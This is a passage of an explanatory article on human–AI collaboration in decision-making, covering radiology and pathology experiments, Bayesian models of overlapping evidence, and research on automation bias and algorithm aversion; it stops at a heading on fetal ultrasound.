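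The AI's AUROC was 0.85, better than that of 78% of the radiologists. Yet showing them its predictions did not reduce their average error, which was 0.226 with only the X-ray and rose by 0.003 with the AI, a change well within chance. The clinical history reduced the error by 0.009, or 4%. The radiologists' probabilities moved about 18% closer to the AI's when they saw its predictions, so they had not ignored it.

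The AI's superiority to the radiologists is less certain than its failure to help them. When Agarwal and colleagues used the other participants' average opinion instead of the specialists' as the standard for accuracy, the AI beat only 43% to 48% of the radiologists, and its predictions made their errors slightly larger. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reports a slightly better result for the team on a broader measure, yes-or-no agreement with the specialists on all 15 findings for which the AI made predictions. Accuracy was 90.09% without the AI and 90.61% with it, or about one fewer error in every 190 judgements.

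### When the predictions helped and harmed

The average effect is about zero because gains and losses offset each other. The predictions helped when the AI gave an abnormality a probability near zero, and did harm when the probability was in the middle of the range. Radiologists who had been unsure did better with the predictions, while those who had been confident that the abnormality was absent did worse.

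Someone who combined the two sources correctly would not do worse on average with any of these predictions, since they could give an uninformative one no weight. To find out what the radiologists did instead, Agarwal and colleagues fitted this formula to their answers:

*log odds with AI = b × evidence from the AI + d × log odds without AI*

The odds are the chance that an abnormality is present divided by the chance that it is absent. On a logarithmic scale, independent pieces of evidence add up. A person who combines the sources correctly has *b* = *d* = 1 and counts only what the AI adds to what they already know as "evidence from the AI".

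The radiologists departed from this in two ways. They gave the AI's evidence too little weight, with an estimated *b* of 0.26 compared with a *d* of 0.88. They also treated that evidence as independent of their own.

Suppose 15% of patients have a certain abnormality, and a radiologist who notices a faint shadow puts the chance at 30%. The AI also gives 30%, based only on the same shadow. The right answer is still 30%. But the shadow has already multiplied the radiologist's odds by 2.4, and a radiologist who thinks the two opinions are independent will multiply them by 2.4 again and arrive at 51%. If the radiologist gives the AI's evidence a weight of only 0.26, the answer is 35%. Underweighting the AI therefore reduces the error from double counting, but it also wastes useful information when the AI's estimate reflects evidence the radiologist missed.

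Underweighting alone can't explain the harm. A person who understands what the AI adds but gives it too little weight moves in the right direction, but not far enough. If their decision changes, it changes to the one the full evidence supports. Double counting can move them past the right answer or in the wrong direction. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their own probabilities on average, whereas using both sources correctly would have lowered them.

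Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the readings by how treating the AI as independent would change the radiologist's estimate, compared with a statistical estimate of the correct change.

| Effect of treating the AI as independent | Share of readings | Observed change in error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the estimate the right way, but not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Moves it the right way, but too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
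| Moves it the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 |

The overall average is close to zero because the gain in the first row nearly cancels the losses in the other two when each row is weighted by its share.

Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent. This doesn't fit another possible explanation, that they fear being sued for a missed finding and so let the AI raise their estimates but never lower them. Still, Agarwal and colleagues did not register this part of the analysis in advance, and they chose their explanation by comparing a few candidate models. The evidence that radiologists combined the sources badly is stronger than the evidence for this exact description of how they did it.

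With the AI, 48% of the radiologists improved. Martin found that among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely gained more. This makes sense if using advice well depends on knowing when your own judgement is weak, but it is only a correlation.

### A model of overlap

In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) worked out how double counting affects a team as the AI improves. In their model, a person estimates a number, such as the severity of a patient's disease. The person starts with a prior, which is their knowledge of what is typical of such patients before they examine this one. The person and the AI then each gather evidence.

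Each source has a precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its errors, so a source with twice the precision has half the average squared error. When sources are independent, their precisions add up. The model needs four quantities:

- **τ0** is the precision of the prior.
- **τH** is the precision of the human's evidence.
- **τA** is the precision of the AI's evidence.
- **λ** is the information overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that the human already has.

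The loss is the average squared error of the final estimate, so lower is better:

*Human alone: 1 / (τ0 + τH)*

*AI alone: 1 / (τ0 + τA)*

*Team: 1 / T + 2λτA / T², where T = τ0 + τH + τA*

The team formula describes a person who knows exactly how accurate both sources are but wrongly believes that they are independent. This person weights each source by its precision. If the sources really were independent, the loss would be 1/*T*. The other term is the added loss from shared evidence, which pushes the human's and the AI's errors in the same direction, so the errors cancel less when the person averages the two sources. The covariance of the two errors is λ/τH, and the weights are τH/*T* and τA/*T*. Twice the product of these three is 2λτA/*T*².

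In the table, τ0 = τH = 1 and λ = 0.67, so the human already has about two-thirds of the AI's evidence. The last column uses Amin and colleagues' formula for an ideal user, who sees the same two opinions but correctly accounts for the overlap.

| AI's precision (τA) | Human alone | AI alone | Team that double counts | Ideal user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.500 | 0.714 | 0.510 | 0.487 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
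| 1.3 | 0.500 | 0.435 | 0.463 | 0.427 |

With the weak AI, the team does worse than the human alone because counting the old information twice adds more error than the AI's small amount of new information removes. When the AI is as precise as the human, the team beats both. With the strong AI, the team still beats the human but loses to the AI.

Rearranging the formulas gives the points at which the ranking changes:

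*The team beats the human when τA > (2λ − 1)(τ0 + τH)*

*The AI beats the team when 2λτA(τ0 + τA) > τH × T*

In this example, the team overtakes the human at a precision of 0.68, and the AI overtakes the team at about 1.10. Complementarity is possible only between these values. With more overlap, the lower limit rises and the upper one falls, and they meet when

*λ = 1/2 + τH / [2(τ0 + τH)]*

which is 0.75 here. Above that, complementarity is impossible at any level of AI precision. Below an overlap of one-half, even a very weak AI helps the person, because most of its evidence is new.

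The limit of 0.75 is specific to this example and would be closer to 1 if the prior were less informative. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents a later version of the model for yes-or-no decisions, in which both answers are equally likely beforehand. In that version, the range for complementarity shrinks as overlap increases but closes only at 100%.

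### The value of independent evidence

Amin and colleagues use a rare disease to show how much an independent second opinion can add. One person in 1,000 has the disease. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of those who have it and 1% of those who don't.

Among 100,000 people, 100 are ill and 99,900 are well. The doctor flags 70 of the ill and 999 of the well, so only 6.5% of those flagged are ill. The AI flags the same number in each group. If their errors are independent, both flag 49 of the ill but only about 10 of the well, so a person with two flags has an 83% chance of being ill. That might justify a risky treatment that one flag alone would not.

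This result depends on the doctor and the AI making independent errors. Suppose the same harmless shadow often misleads both, so that the AI also flags half of the 999 healthy people whom the doctor flagged. Each is still exactly as accurate as before, but the people flagged by both now include 49 who are ill and about 500 who are healthy, so the chance of illness is 9%. A doctor who has learned that two flags mean an 83% chance of illness would treat about ten healthy people for every ill one.

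The most accurate AI may therefore not be the best one to give to a doctor. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Moehring, one of the researchers behind the radiology experiment, suggests that a slightly weaker AI could improve a team more if its information is independent of what the human already sees. The same happens in the model. With τ0 = τH = 1 as before, an AI with a precision of 1.0 and an overlap of 0.67 gives a team loss of 0.482, while one with a precision of 0.8 and an overlap of 0.2 gives 0.398. A hospital that compared only the AIs' standalone scores would buy the first, even though its doctors would be more accurate with the second.

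### Whether automation is inevitable

As the AI in the model improves, it eventually does better alone than with a person. Amin and colleagues conclude that "automation is inevitable" as AI capabilities increase, if people's use of AI does not improve. This follows from their assumptions, but each of them could be false.

The AI can overtake the team only if it can access enough of the relevant evidence. Amin and colleagues divide the evidence into a part that the AI could access, such as test results, and a part that it can't, such as some of what a doctor notices at the bedside. Suppose the doctor in the worked example has 100 equally informative pieces of evidence, so the AI needs about 110 to overtake the team. At an overlap of 0.67, the doctor already has 67% of everything the AI could access. If the AI could access all 100 of the doctor's pieces, its pool contains about 149, and a good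 enough AI will pass 110. If it could access only 60 of them, its pool contains about 90, so even a perfect AI stays below the threshold and the team does better than either party alone.

The radiology experiment suggests that such private evidence matters, since the clinical history improved the radiologists' estimates and the AI did not have it. But AI need not always lack the history. The researchers say that it was hard to use for training because of logistics and privacy law, not because software can't process it. An AI that reads the notes as well as the X-ray would have more evidence. What a doctor learns by touching a patient's abdomen may stay unavailable to AI for longer.

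The model also assumes that overlap stays the same as AI improves. Amin and colleagues justify this by supposing that a better AI draws more evidence at random from the same pool, so the proportions of new and familiar evidence stay constant. They acknowledge that new sensors or changes in how people work could alter the overlap. Kong and colleagues, the same six researchers, later estimated the overlap for two AIs using data from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two language models, both now old. The estimated overlap was 0.13 for the weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b, and 0.07 for the stronger one, GPT-4o. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but if better AI tends to bring a larger share of new evidence, AI will have to improve more than the constant-overlap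 model implies before it outperforms the team.

The ChatBench results also show that an AI can outperform a human-AI team even when the human's and the AI's evidence hardly overlaps. Workers answered 61.2% of questions correctly alone and 82.4% with AI. Workers using GPT-4o scored 85.1%, but GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%. With Llama, the team and the AI were about equal, at 79.5% and 78.7%. Kong and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that workers ignored the overlap completely, though they could not tell how well workers allowed for it. They attribute most of the shortfall to a lack of trust, because workers gave the AI only 28.5% of the ideal weight. At that level of trust, their model predicts that a person who treats the AI as independent will do worse than the AI alone once the AI's evidence is about 2.3 times as informative as their own, even with no overlap.

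That estimate of trust may be too low. Kong and colleagues calculated the ideal weight from how often each model answered a given question correctly over as many as 50 attempts, but a worker saw only one response and didn't know that record. Some of the apparent distrust may therefore have been reasonable uncertainty about whether the AI was right. The researchers also simulated a rule that chose between the two answers using the worker's stated confidence and the AI's record. It did 2.6 percentage points better than the actual workers for GPT-4o but 1.4 points worse for Llama. Unlike the rule, workers could read Llama's reasoning and sometimes notice that it was wrong.

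In the model of Kong and colleagues, more trust helps people use a strong AI but increases the harm from double counting with a weak one. A person who gives the AI full weight and ignores overlap can be harmed once overlap exceeds 50%. At the level of trust estimated in ChatBench, harm requires an overlap above about 86%, far more than was measured there. A campaign to make doctors trust their AI could therefore backfire where the AI is weak and uses the same evidence as they do.

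The remaining assumption is that people never learn, which is the only reason the AI overtakes the team in the worked example. The ideal user still beats the AI at a precision of 1.3 (0.427 to 0.435), and can never do worse than the AI because they can always adopt its answer. But their advantage may become too small to justify their time, so automation could still be sensible.

Practice alone did not seem to help in the radiology experiment. The AI's effect on accuracy did not change detectably over the four sessions of the second design, and Agarwal and colleagues say that studying training or longer experience would need different experiments. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) did find a change in radiologists' behaviour over about five years in a hospital system that used AI to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Across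 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists, the share of the AI's positive findings that radiologists rejected fell from 30% in the first year to 12% by the second, and then levelled off.

So people's use of AI changes, although the model assumes it stays fixed. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't tell whether the radiologists had learned when the AI was right or had simply begun to defer to it. Patient mortality stayed roughly the same, but it is too coarse a measure to settle the question because many other things affect survival. To tell, researchers would need to know which rejections were correct. If the radiologists had learned, the findings they stopped rejecting would be mainly true ones, and they would still reject the false ones.

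## Automation bias and algorithm aversion

People can rely on an AI too much or too little. Psychologists study these mistakes as automation bias and algorithm aversion.

Automation bias takes two forms. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong suggestion without checking it against other available information, or even though that information contradicts it. For example, a pharmacist might dispense a dose that software wrongly recommends, even though the patient's chart shows it is unsafe. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, such as a drug interaction that triggered no alert.

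Automation bias is easy to confuse with complacency, reasonable trust and anchoring. Complacency is reduced monitoring. A pharmacist who stops reading charts is complacent even when the software makes no mistakes. One who reads the chart but trusts the software over it makes a commission error without being complacent. Reasonable trust means following a usually correct system when checking it would prevent too little harm to justify the effort. Anchoring is a pull towards whichever opinion is heard first, so it would affect the pharmacist just as much if the suggestion came from a colleague.

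### The flight-task experiments

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka and their colleagues did much of the founding work in the 1990s, using simulated flight tasks. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and four gauges, and had to press a button when they passed a marked point on the map or a gauge entered its red zone.

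Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the map and gauges were always right.

| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
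| 6 with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. The scoring overstates how well the unaided students handled the unannounced events, because even a wrong response counted as noticing. But the same rule applied to both groups, so it doesn't explain the difference.

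Despite these errors, the aid improved the total score, because it added about 11 correct responses where it worked and lost about six where it failed. The team beat the unaided human and roughly matched the aid's score of 88 on its own. If the gain and loss per event stayed the same, the aid would stop helping once it failed on about one event in five, though students would probably check a worse aid more often.

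Comparison with the unaided group shows that the aid caused most of the omissions. The commission errors are harder to interpret because no group received the same wrong instructions from a person, and some students might have obeyed any adviser.

The students followed the aid even though they didn't think it was nearly perfect. On average, they believed that it announced 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. Those who thought it made more mistakes tended to make fewer errors themselves, though. The aid also didn't measurably improve performance on the joystick task, so the students gained nothing there from checking the gauges less.

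*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) explains both complacency and automation bias through attention. Complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with an automated one for a person's attention. In Skitka's experiment, the joystick needed constant attention and the gauges seldom did, so a student with an aid could easily leave the gauges to it. This directly explains omission errors. A commission error can happen in the same way if the student never looks at the gauge, or looks without taking in what it shows. Experienced pilots were prone to something similar in a simulator study reported in *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues. When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they often "remembered" expected signals that had not been there.

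### Losing confidence in algorithms

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, studied the opposite mistake. Participants chose whether to tie their pay to an algorithm's future forecasts or a human's. Those who had first seen the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. The researchers' explanation is that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

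This doesn't mean that people always prefer human advice. In six experiments, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm. They measured this with the weight of advice:

*Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)*

Someone who first guesses 40, is advised 60 and settles on 45 has given the advice a weight of 0.25. People can give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's and still give it too little, and Logg and colleagues found that people underweight advice in general. Giving an algorithm more weight than a person is therefore compatible with the aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues describe, particularly since that aversion appears after people have watched the algorithm err.

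People may rely on AI too little more often than they rely on it too much. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2025 systematic review by Hemmer and colleagues that found this pattern in human-AI systems, though with large differences between contexts. The knee MRI study described earlier fits the pattern, since the radiologists usually kept their first answer even when it was wrong and the AI's was right.

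### How each mistake lowers the team's score

A team that accepts every AI answer gets the same score as the AI alone, and a team that ignores every AI answer gets the same score as the unaided person. Automation bias can therefore lower a team's score below the unaided person's if the AI is the weaker of the two, but it can't by itself lower the score below the AI's. Algorithm aversion can lower the score below the AI's but not below the unaided person's. A team that scores worse than both must be choosing badly between their answers, or making mistakes on questions that both got right.

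When people answer before seeing the AI's output, researchers usually measure automation bias by how often people give up a right answer when the AI is wrong. They measure the opposite mistake by how often people keep a wrong answer when the AI is right. Measuring omission errors requires an unaided control group like Skitka's, because people also miss things without any aid.

Like the reliance patterns, these rates don't show why someone made a mistake. Campagner and colleagues associate wrongly rejecting the AI's answer with "self-anchoring", or sticking to one's own first judgement, and list algorithm aversion as a bias behind *correct* overrides. A radiologist who distrusts all software will sometimes be right to reject its answer. To show that people are averse to algorithms specifically, researchers have to compare how people treat the same advice when it comes from an algorithm and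 when it comes from a human.

It is also unfair to blame someone for following one wrong output without knowing how often it was right to follow the AI. Suppose a doctor can't tell an AI's good answers from its bad ones. The AI is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, and the doctor alone would be right in 800. Always following the AI is the better policy, because it produces 50 errors instead of 200. An investigator who sees only one of those 50 cases might call it automation bias. Before blaming the doctor, the investigator should find out how reliable the AI was in similar cases and how hard it would have been to check its answer. The students in Skitka's study had a weaker excuse, since an accurate gauge was on the same screen.

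### An aid that is right 95% of the time

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that tests should measure how well people catch an AI's errors together with how well they leave its correct output alone. For example, suppose an aid answers yes-or-no questions and is right 95% of the time. If its user catches half of its errors but also overrides 5% of its correct answers, accuracy falls to about 93%, because the user introduces more errors than they fix.

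In 10,000 cases, the aid makes 500 errors, and the user corrects 250 of them. But the user also overrides 475 of the 9,500 correct answers. The team is right in 9,275 cases, or 92.75%, which is worse than the aid alone. In general:

*Team accuracy − aid accuracy = c × (1 − a) − w × a*

Here *a* is the aid's accuracy, *c* is the share of its errors that the user catches, and *w* is the share of its correct answers that the user overrides. The table shows three aids, with *c* and *w* held constant.

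| Aid alone | Errors corrected per 10,000 | Errors added per 10,000 | Team | Highest *w* that does no harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,000 | 400 | 86.00% | 12.5% |
| 95% | 250 | 475 | 92.75% | 2.6% |
| 99% | 50 | 495 | 94.55% | 0.5% |

This user improves any aid that is less than about 91% accurate and worsens any that is more accurate. The user is just as careful with the 99% aid, but has few errors to correct and many correct answers to wrongly change.

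In the same example, a remedy for one mistake can worsen the other. If a warning about automation bias makes the user more sceptical, they might catch 70% of errors but override 10% of correct answers. With the 95% aid, the team's accuracy would then fall from 92.75% to 89%. If a campaign to build trust instead makes the user catch only 20% of errors and override 1% of correct answers, accuracy rises to 95.05%, just above the aid alone. With the 80% aid, the same campaign lowers the team's accuracy from 86% to 83.2%. Whether users need more or less trust therefore depends on the aid's accuracy and on which errors matter most. With the 95% aid, the trusting user misses 400 of the aid's 500 errors instead of 250, and some of those could be dangerous.

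### Why people hold back very reliable aids

People could avoid this loss by overriding aids less as the aids improve, but experiments suggest that they don't adjust enough. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) tested 127 people on a detection task with and without an aid, varying the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty. It compared their performance with the best possible use of both their own judgment and the aid. Participants fell furthest short when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, the two conditions in which they should have relied on it most. That benchmark is stricter than the aid's own score, so falling short of it doesn't prove that they did worse than the aid.

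In two experiments on screening luggage X-rays, Rieger and Manzey (2020) found that people using an automated aid mostly did worse than the aid alone. Cutting the time per image from 9 seconds to 4.5 never improved overall performance, although hurried people might be expected to defer more to the aid and so do better.

In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes this pattern with the German word *verschlimmbessern*, to make something worse by trying to improve it. Drawing on a 2025 paper by Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey on highly reliable decision aids, the article offers three explanations: people responsible for a decision want to contribute to it, they underestimate the aid's accuracy, and they trust human judgement more than a machine's. The students in Skitka's study underestimated their aid's accuracy by about 13 percentage points.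 The wish to contribute is a plausible explanation but harder to test, because a person who overrides an aid to feel useful will usually also have a reason to think it is wrong.

Users rarely know which outputs are wrong, and a very reliable aid makes few errors for them to learn from. Someone who uses a 99% accurate aid on 30 cases will probably not see it fail.

### Training, accountability and explanations

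Skitka tested several remedies in a second experiment with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. One group received the normal instructions, which said that they could check the aid. A second group was told that they must check it, and a third also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid.

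Students who had the lesson about errors followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 under normal training. Telling students that they must check, showing the "Verify" prompt and adding a second crew member made no significant difference. Nothing reduced omissions. This makes sense if attention is the problem, since a trained student can check an instruction from the aid but gets no cue when the aid misses an event. Skitka looked only at these two kinds of error, so the study could not show whether the lesson also made students reject more correct instructions.

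The evidence that making people accountable reduces automation bias is weak. In the simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

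Explanations are a popular remedy, but they often increase people's trust in an AI without helping them judge when to trust it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong. The human-AI team did no better with explanations than when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 studies, also found that explanations can increase clinicians' trust in wrong recommendations. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* describes an experiment in which people judged whether patients were heading for an emergency. Wrong AI predictions badly impaired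 their decisions, even when the accompanying data contradicted the prediction.

According to earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance on AI when checking its output is much easier than solving the problem oneself. If an AI says that a patient is allergic to penicillin and highlights the line in the records, a doctor can confirm it in seconds. If it predicts a 30% risk of a stroke and lists the factors it weighed most, the doctor still can't tell whether 30% is right. Telling people where an AI is weak also helps them decide which outputs to check. *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* (Rieger, Schindler and colleagues, 2025) found that doing so improved the team's performance.

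Making people answer before seeing the AI's advice can reduce over-reliance but may also entrench their own mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Tightly limiting these changes keeps bad ones from doing much damage, but it also prevents people from correcting large errors. The method suits numerical forecasts better than yes-or-no decisions, where any change reverses the answer.

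## Wrong AI suggestions in radiology and pathology

The flight-task experiments used students and simulated gauges. Radiologists have worked with automated suggestions on real patients since 1998, when the FDA approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms. Radiologists' results with CAD were disappointing, but hospital records could not show how much of this was due to wrong suggestions. Later experiments, in which researchers chose or recorded each suggestion, provide more direct evidence.

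### Computer-aided detection in mammography

The FDA approved CAD, which marks suspicious spots on mammograms, after promising results on old mammograms with known outcomes. Extra payments from Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, helped it spread quickly. By 2008, radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

Researchers first measured the effect of computer-aided detection (CAD) in ordinary practice at 43 facilities in three US states, using 429,345 mammograms from 1998 to 2002. Seven facilities adopted CAD during those years, so the researchers could compare their results before and after adoption, and with those of the 36 facilities that never used it.

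| Seven facilities that adopted CAD | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Mammograms leading to recall | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

For every 1,000 mammograms, radiologists using CAD recalled about 31 more women and ordered about three more biopsies, but found almost the same number of cancers. The fall in specificity could not easily be chance, but the rise in sensitivity could, because only 156 of the mammograms read with CAD came from women with cancer. After adjustment for differences between patients and radiologists, the AUROC across all 43 facilities was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it.

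A later analysis of 1.6 million mammograms at 90 centres found a much smaller loss. Where radiologists adopted CAD, specificity fell from 91.9% to 91.4% and sensitivity stayed the same, according to NEJM Clinician.

A third study compared 495,818 digital mammograms that radiologists read with CAD between 2003 and 2009 with 129,807 that they read without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, and specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%. Radiologists in the earlier studies read film and may still have been learning to use CAD, which could have hidden a benefit. In this study, leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference.

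Among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD, the odds of catching a cancer were about half as high with CAD. At that rate, a radiologist who catches 87% of cancers unaided would catch about 78% with CAD. This estimate is weak because its confidence interval runs from a very large drop to almost none. These radiologists also used CAD for nearly all of their mammograms, so the few they read without it may have been unusual.

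The records don't include which spots the software marked. Radiologists may have recalled healthy women because of false marks or passed over cancers that had no mark, or the software may have added too little information to help. Researchers need to know what the software suggested in each case to tell these explanations apart.

### Planted errors on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, made up the AI suggestions so that they could control which were wrong. They told 27 radiologists that an AI system had rated 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which runs from 1 (nothing found) to 5 (very probably cancer). The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The three groups of radiologists averaged 2.8, 5.4 and 15.2 years of experience, according to AuntMinnie's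 *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023).

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct over all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

The last column combines the other two in proportion to the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions. The invented AI was right in 70% of these cases, so the less experienced groups did worse than they would have by copying it. They misrated about a fifth of the mammograms it rated correctly and corrected only about a fifth to a quarter of its mistakes. The inexperienced group was especially likely to follow a suggestion that overstated the danger.

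We can't tell from the experiment exactly how much of the drop from about 80% to 20% wrong advice caused, though the whole drop is often attributed to it. As Diagnostic Imaging notes, the experiment had no comparison with unaided reading. Each radiologist also saw right and wrong suggestions on different mammograms, so we don't know how many of the 12 they would have misrated anyway. A wrong rating doesn't necessarily harm the patient. A radiologist who confuses category 1 with category 2, a benign finding, would not order further tests in either case.

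Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, secretly shifted 30% of an AI's ratings by one category. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms in three sessions at least a month apart: first unaided, then with the AI's rating, and then with the rating and a heatmap of the areas that had influenced it most. The radiologists saw the AI's rating before giving their own in half of the altered cases, and afterwards in the other half.

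Without the heatmap, the radiologists followed 36.1% of the altered ratings when they saw the rating first and 33.9% when they answered first, so answering first made little difference here. With the heatmap, the rates fell to 17.8% and 17.2%. This is a better result than most research on explanations would suggest, but the radiologists only saw the heatmaps in the last session, when they were reading the same mammograms for the third time, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

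According to the review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays, including experts, also followed wrong AI advice, even when they had heard that the system was unreliable.

### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

The same review describes an experiment with pathologists, who examine tissue under a microscope. An AI assistant improved their overall performance but led them to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied estimates of the percentage of tumour cells in a piece of tissue, on which even experts often disagree. The estimate matters because a genetic test needs enough tumour DNA to work. If a pathologist overestimates the percentage, the test may miss a mutation, and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

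Twenty-eight people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists, estimated the tumour share in 20 images, then did so again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. They had a ten-second countdown for half of the images in each round. The AI was a real model trained on one collection of breast cancer images. It was very accurate on about half of the study's images but made large errors on many of the others.

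The AI reduced the typical error in participants' estimates from about 14 percentage points to 12. But a laboratory also has to decide whether a sample has enough tumour cells for a test, and Rosbach and colleagues used a threshold of 25% to judge that decision. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, participants moved to the AI's side of the threshold. These switches did more harm than good, since 38 reversed a correct first judgement and 29 corrected a mistake.

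The 38 harmful reversals make up about 7% of all 560 assisted estimates, which Rosbach and colleagues report as the rate of automation bias. The 560 include many cases in which the AI was right, so 7% isn't the chance that a pathologist will follow a wrong suggestion. The share would be higher among cases where the AI was wrong and the pathologist had been right. But some reversals may be ordinary inconsistency between sessions, since nobody repeated the task without AI, as in the Twilt study.

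Time pressure did not change the number of harmful reversals, which was 19 both with and without the countdown. The final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 points under time pressure and 19 points without it. With so few cases and such widely varying errors, that difference could be due to chance. The evidence that hurried participants relied more on the AI is stronger, because it comes from all the estimates. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (copying it), their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54.

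More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Rosbach and colleagues call the general pull towards the AI's estimate "anchoring", but a pull of this size is not always a mistake. Averaging two independent, equally good estimates is sensible, and here it improved the typical estimate. The pull becomes a problem when people cannot tell which of the AI's estimates deserve less weight. Participants gave the AI's poor estimates less weight than its good ones, but still enough to be misled.

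The ten-second countdown may not reproduce real time pressure well, since that comes from a long queue of samples. In their first report on the experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) add that leaving out patients' clinical background may have made participants less careful than they are at work.

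### Mammograms that a real AI misread

An AI's real mistakes may be harder to spot than invented ones, because they tend to occur on difficult images. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, asked ten readers from the British breast screening programme to judge 60 mammograms alone, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 healthy women whom it had wrongly flagged.

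Readers' median sensitivity for the cancers that the AI had missed fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. The additional misses are omission errors, like those in the flight-task experiments. Eye-tracking also recorded slightly fewer fixations per second on these mammograms, which is consistent with readers searching them less thoroughly.

Readers did better with the AI on the healthy women it had wrongly flagged, and their specificity rose from 21% to 39%. These cases were hard, since unaided readers would have recalled most of these women too. Readers may have improved because the software displayed marks with suspicion scores as low as 10 out of 100, and a low score could reassure a reader who was already worried about that spot. In an example in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the AI's marks on a normal mammogram had scores of 10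 and 35, and the number of readers who wrongly marked something for recall fell from six to two with the AI.

Part of both results could also have a simpler explanation. If readers were less willing to recall women in the second round for any reason, they would miss more cancers and clear more healthy women. Taib and colleagues conclude that developers should concentrate on reducing missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false alarms. Their data support this for mammograms with low-scoring marks, but the conclusion does not hold for every kind of scan.

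AI also does not always make readers look less carefully. An AI mark draws their attention to one place, which helps when the cancer is there. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) describes an eye-tracking study by Gommers and colleagues in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. With AI, the radiologists were more accurate and spent more time on areas that contained real lesions.

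### Fetal ultrasound

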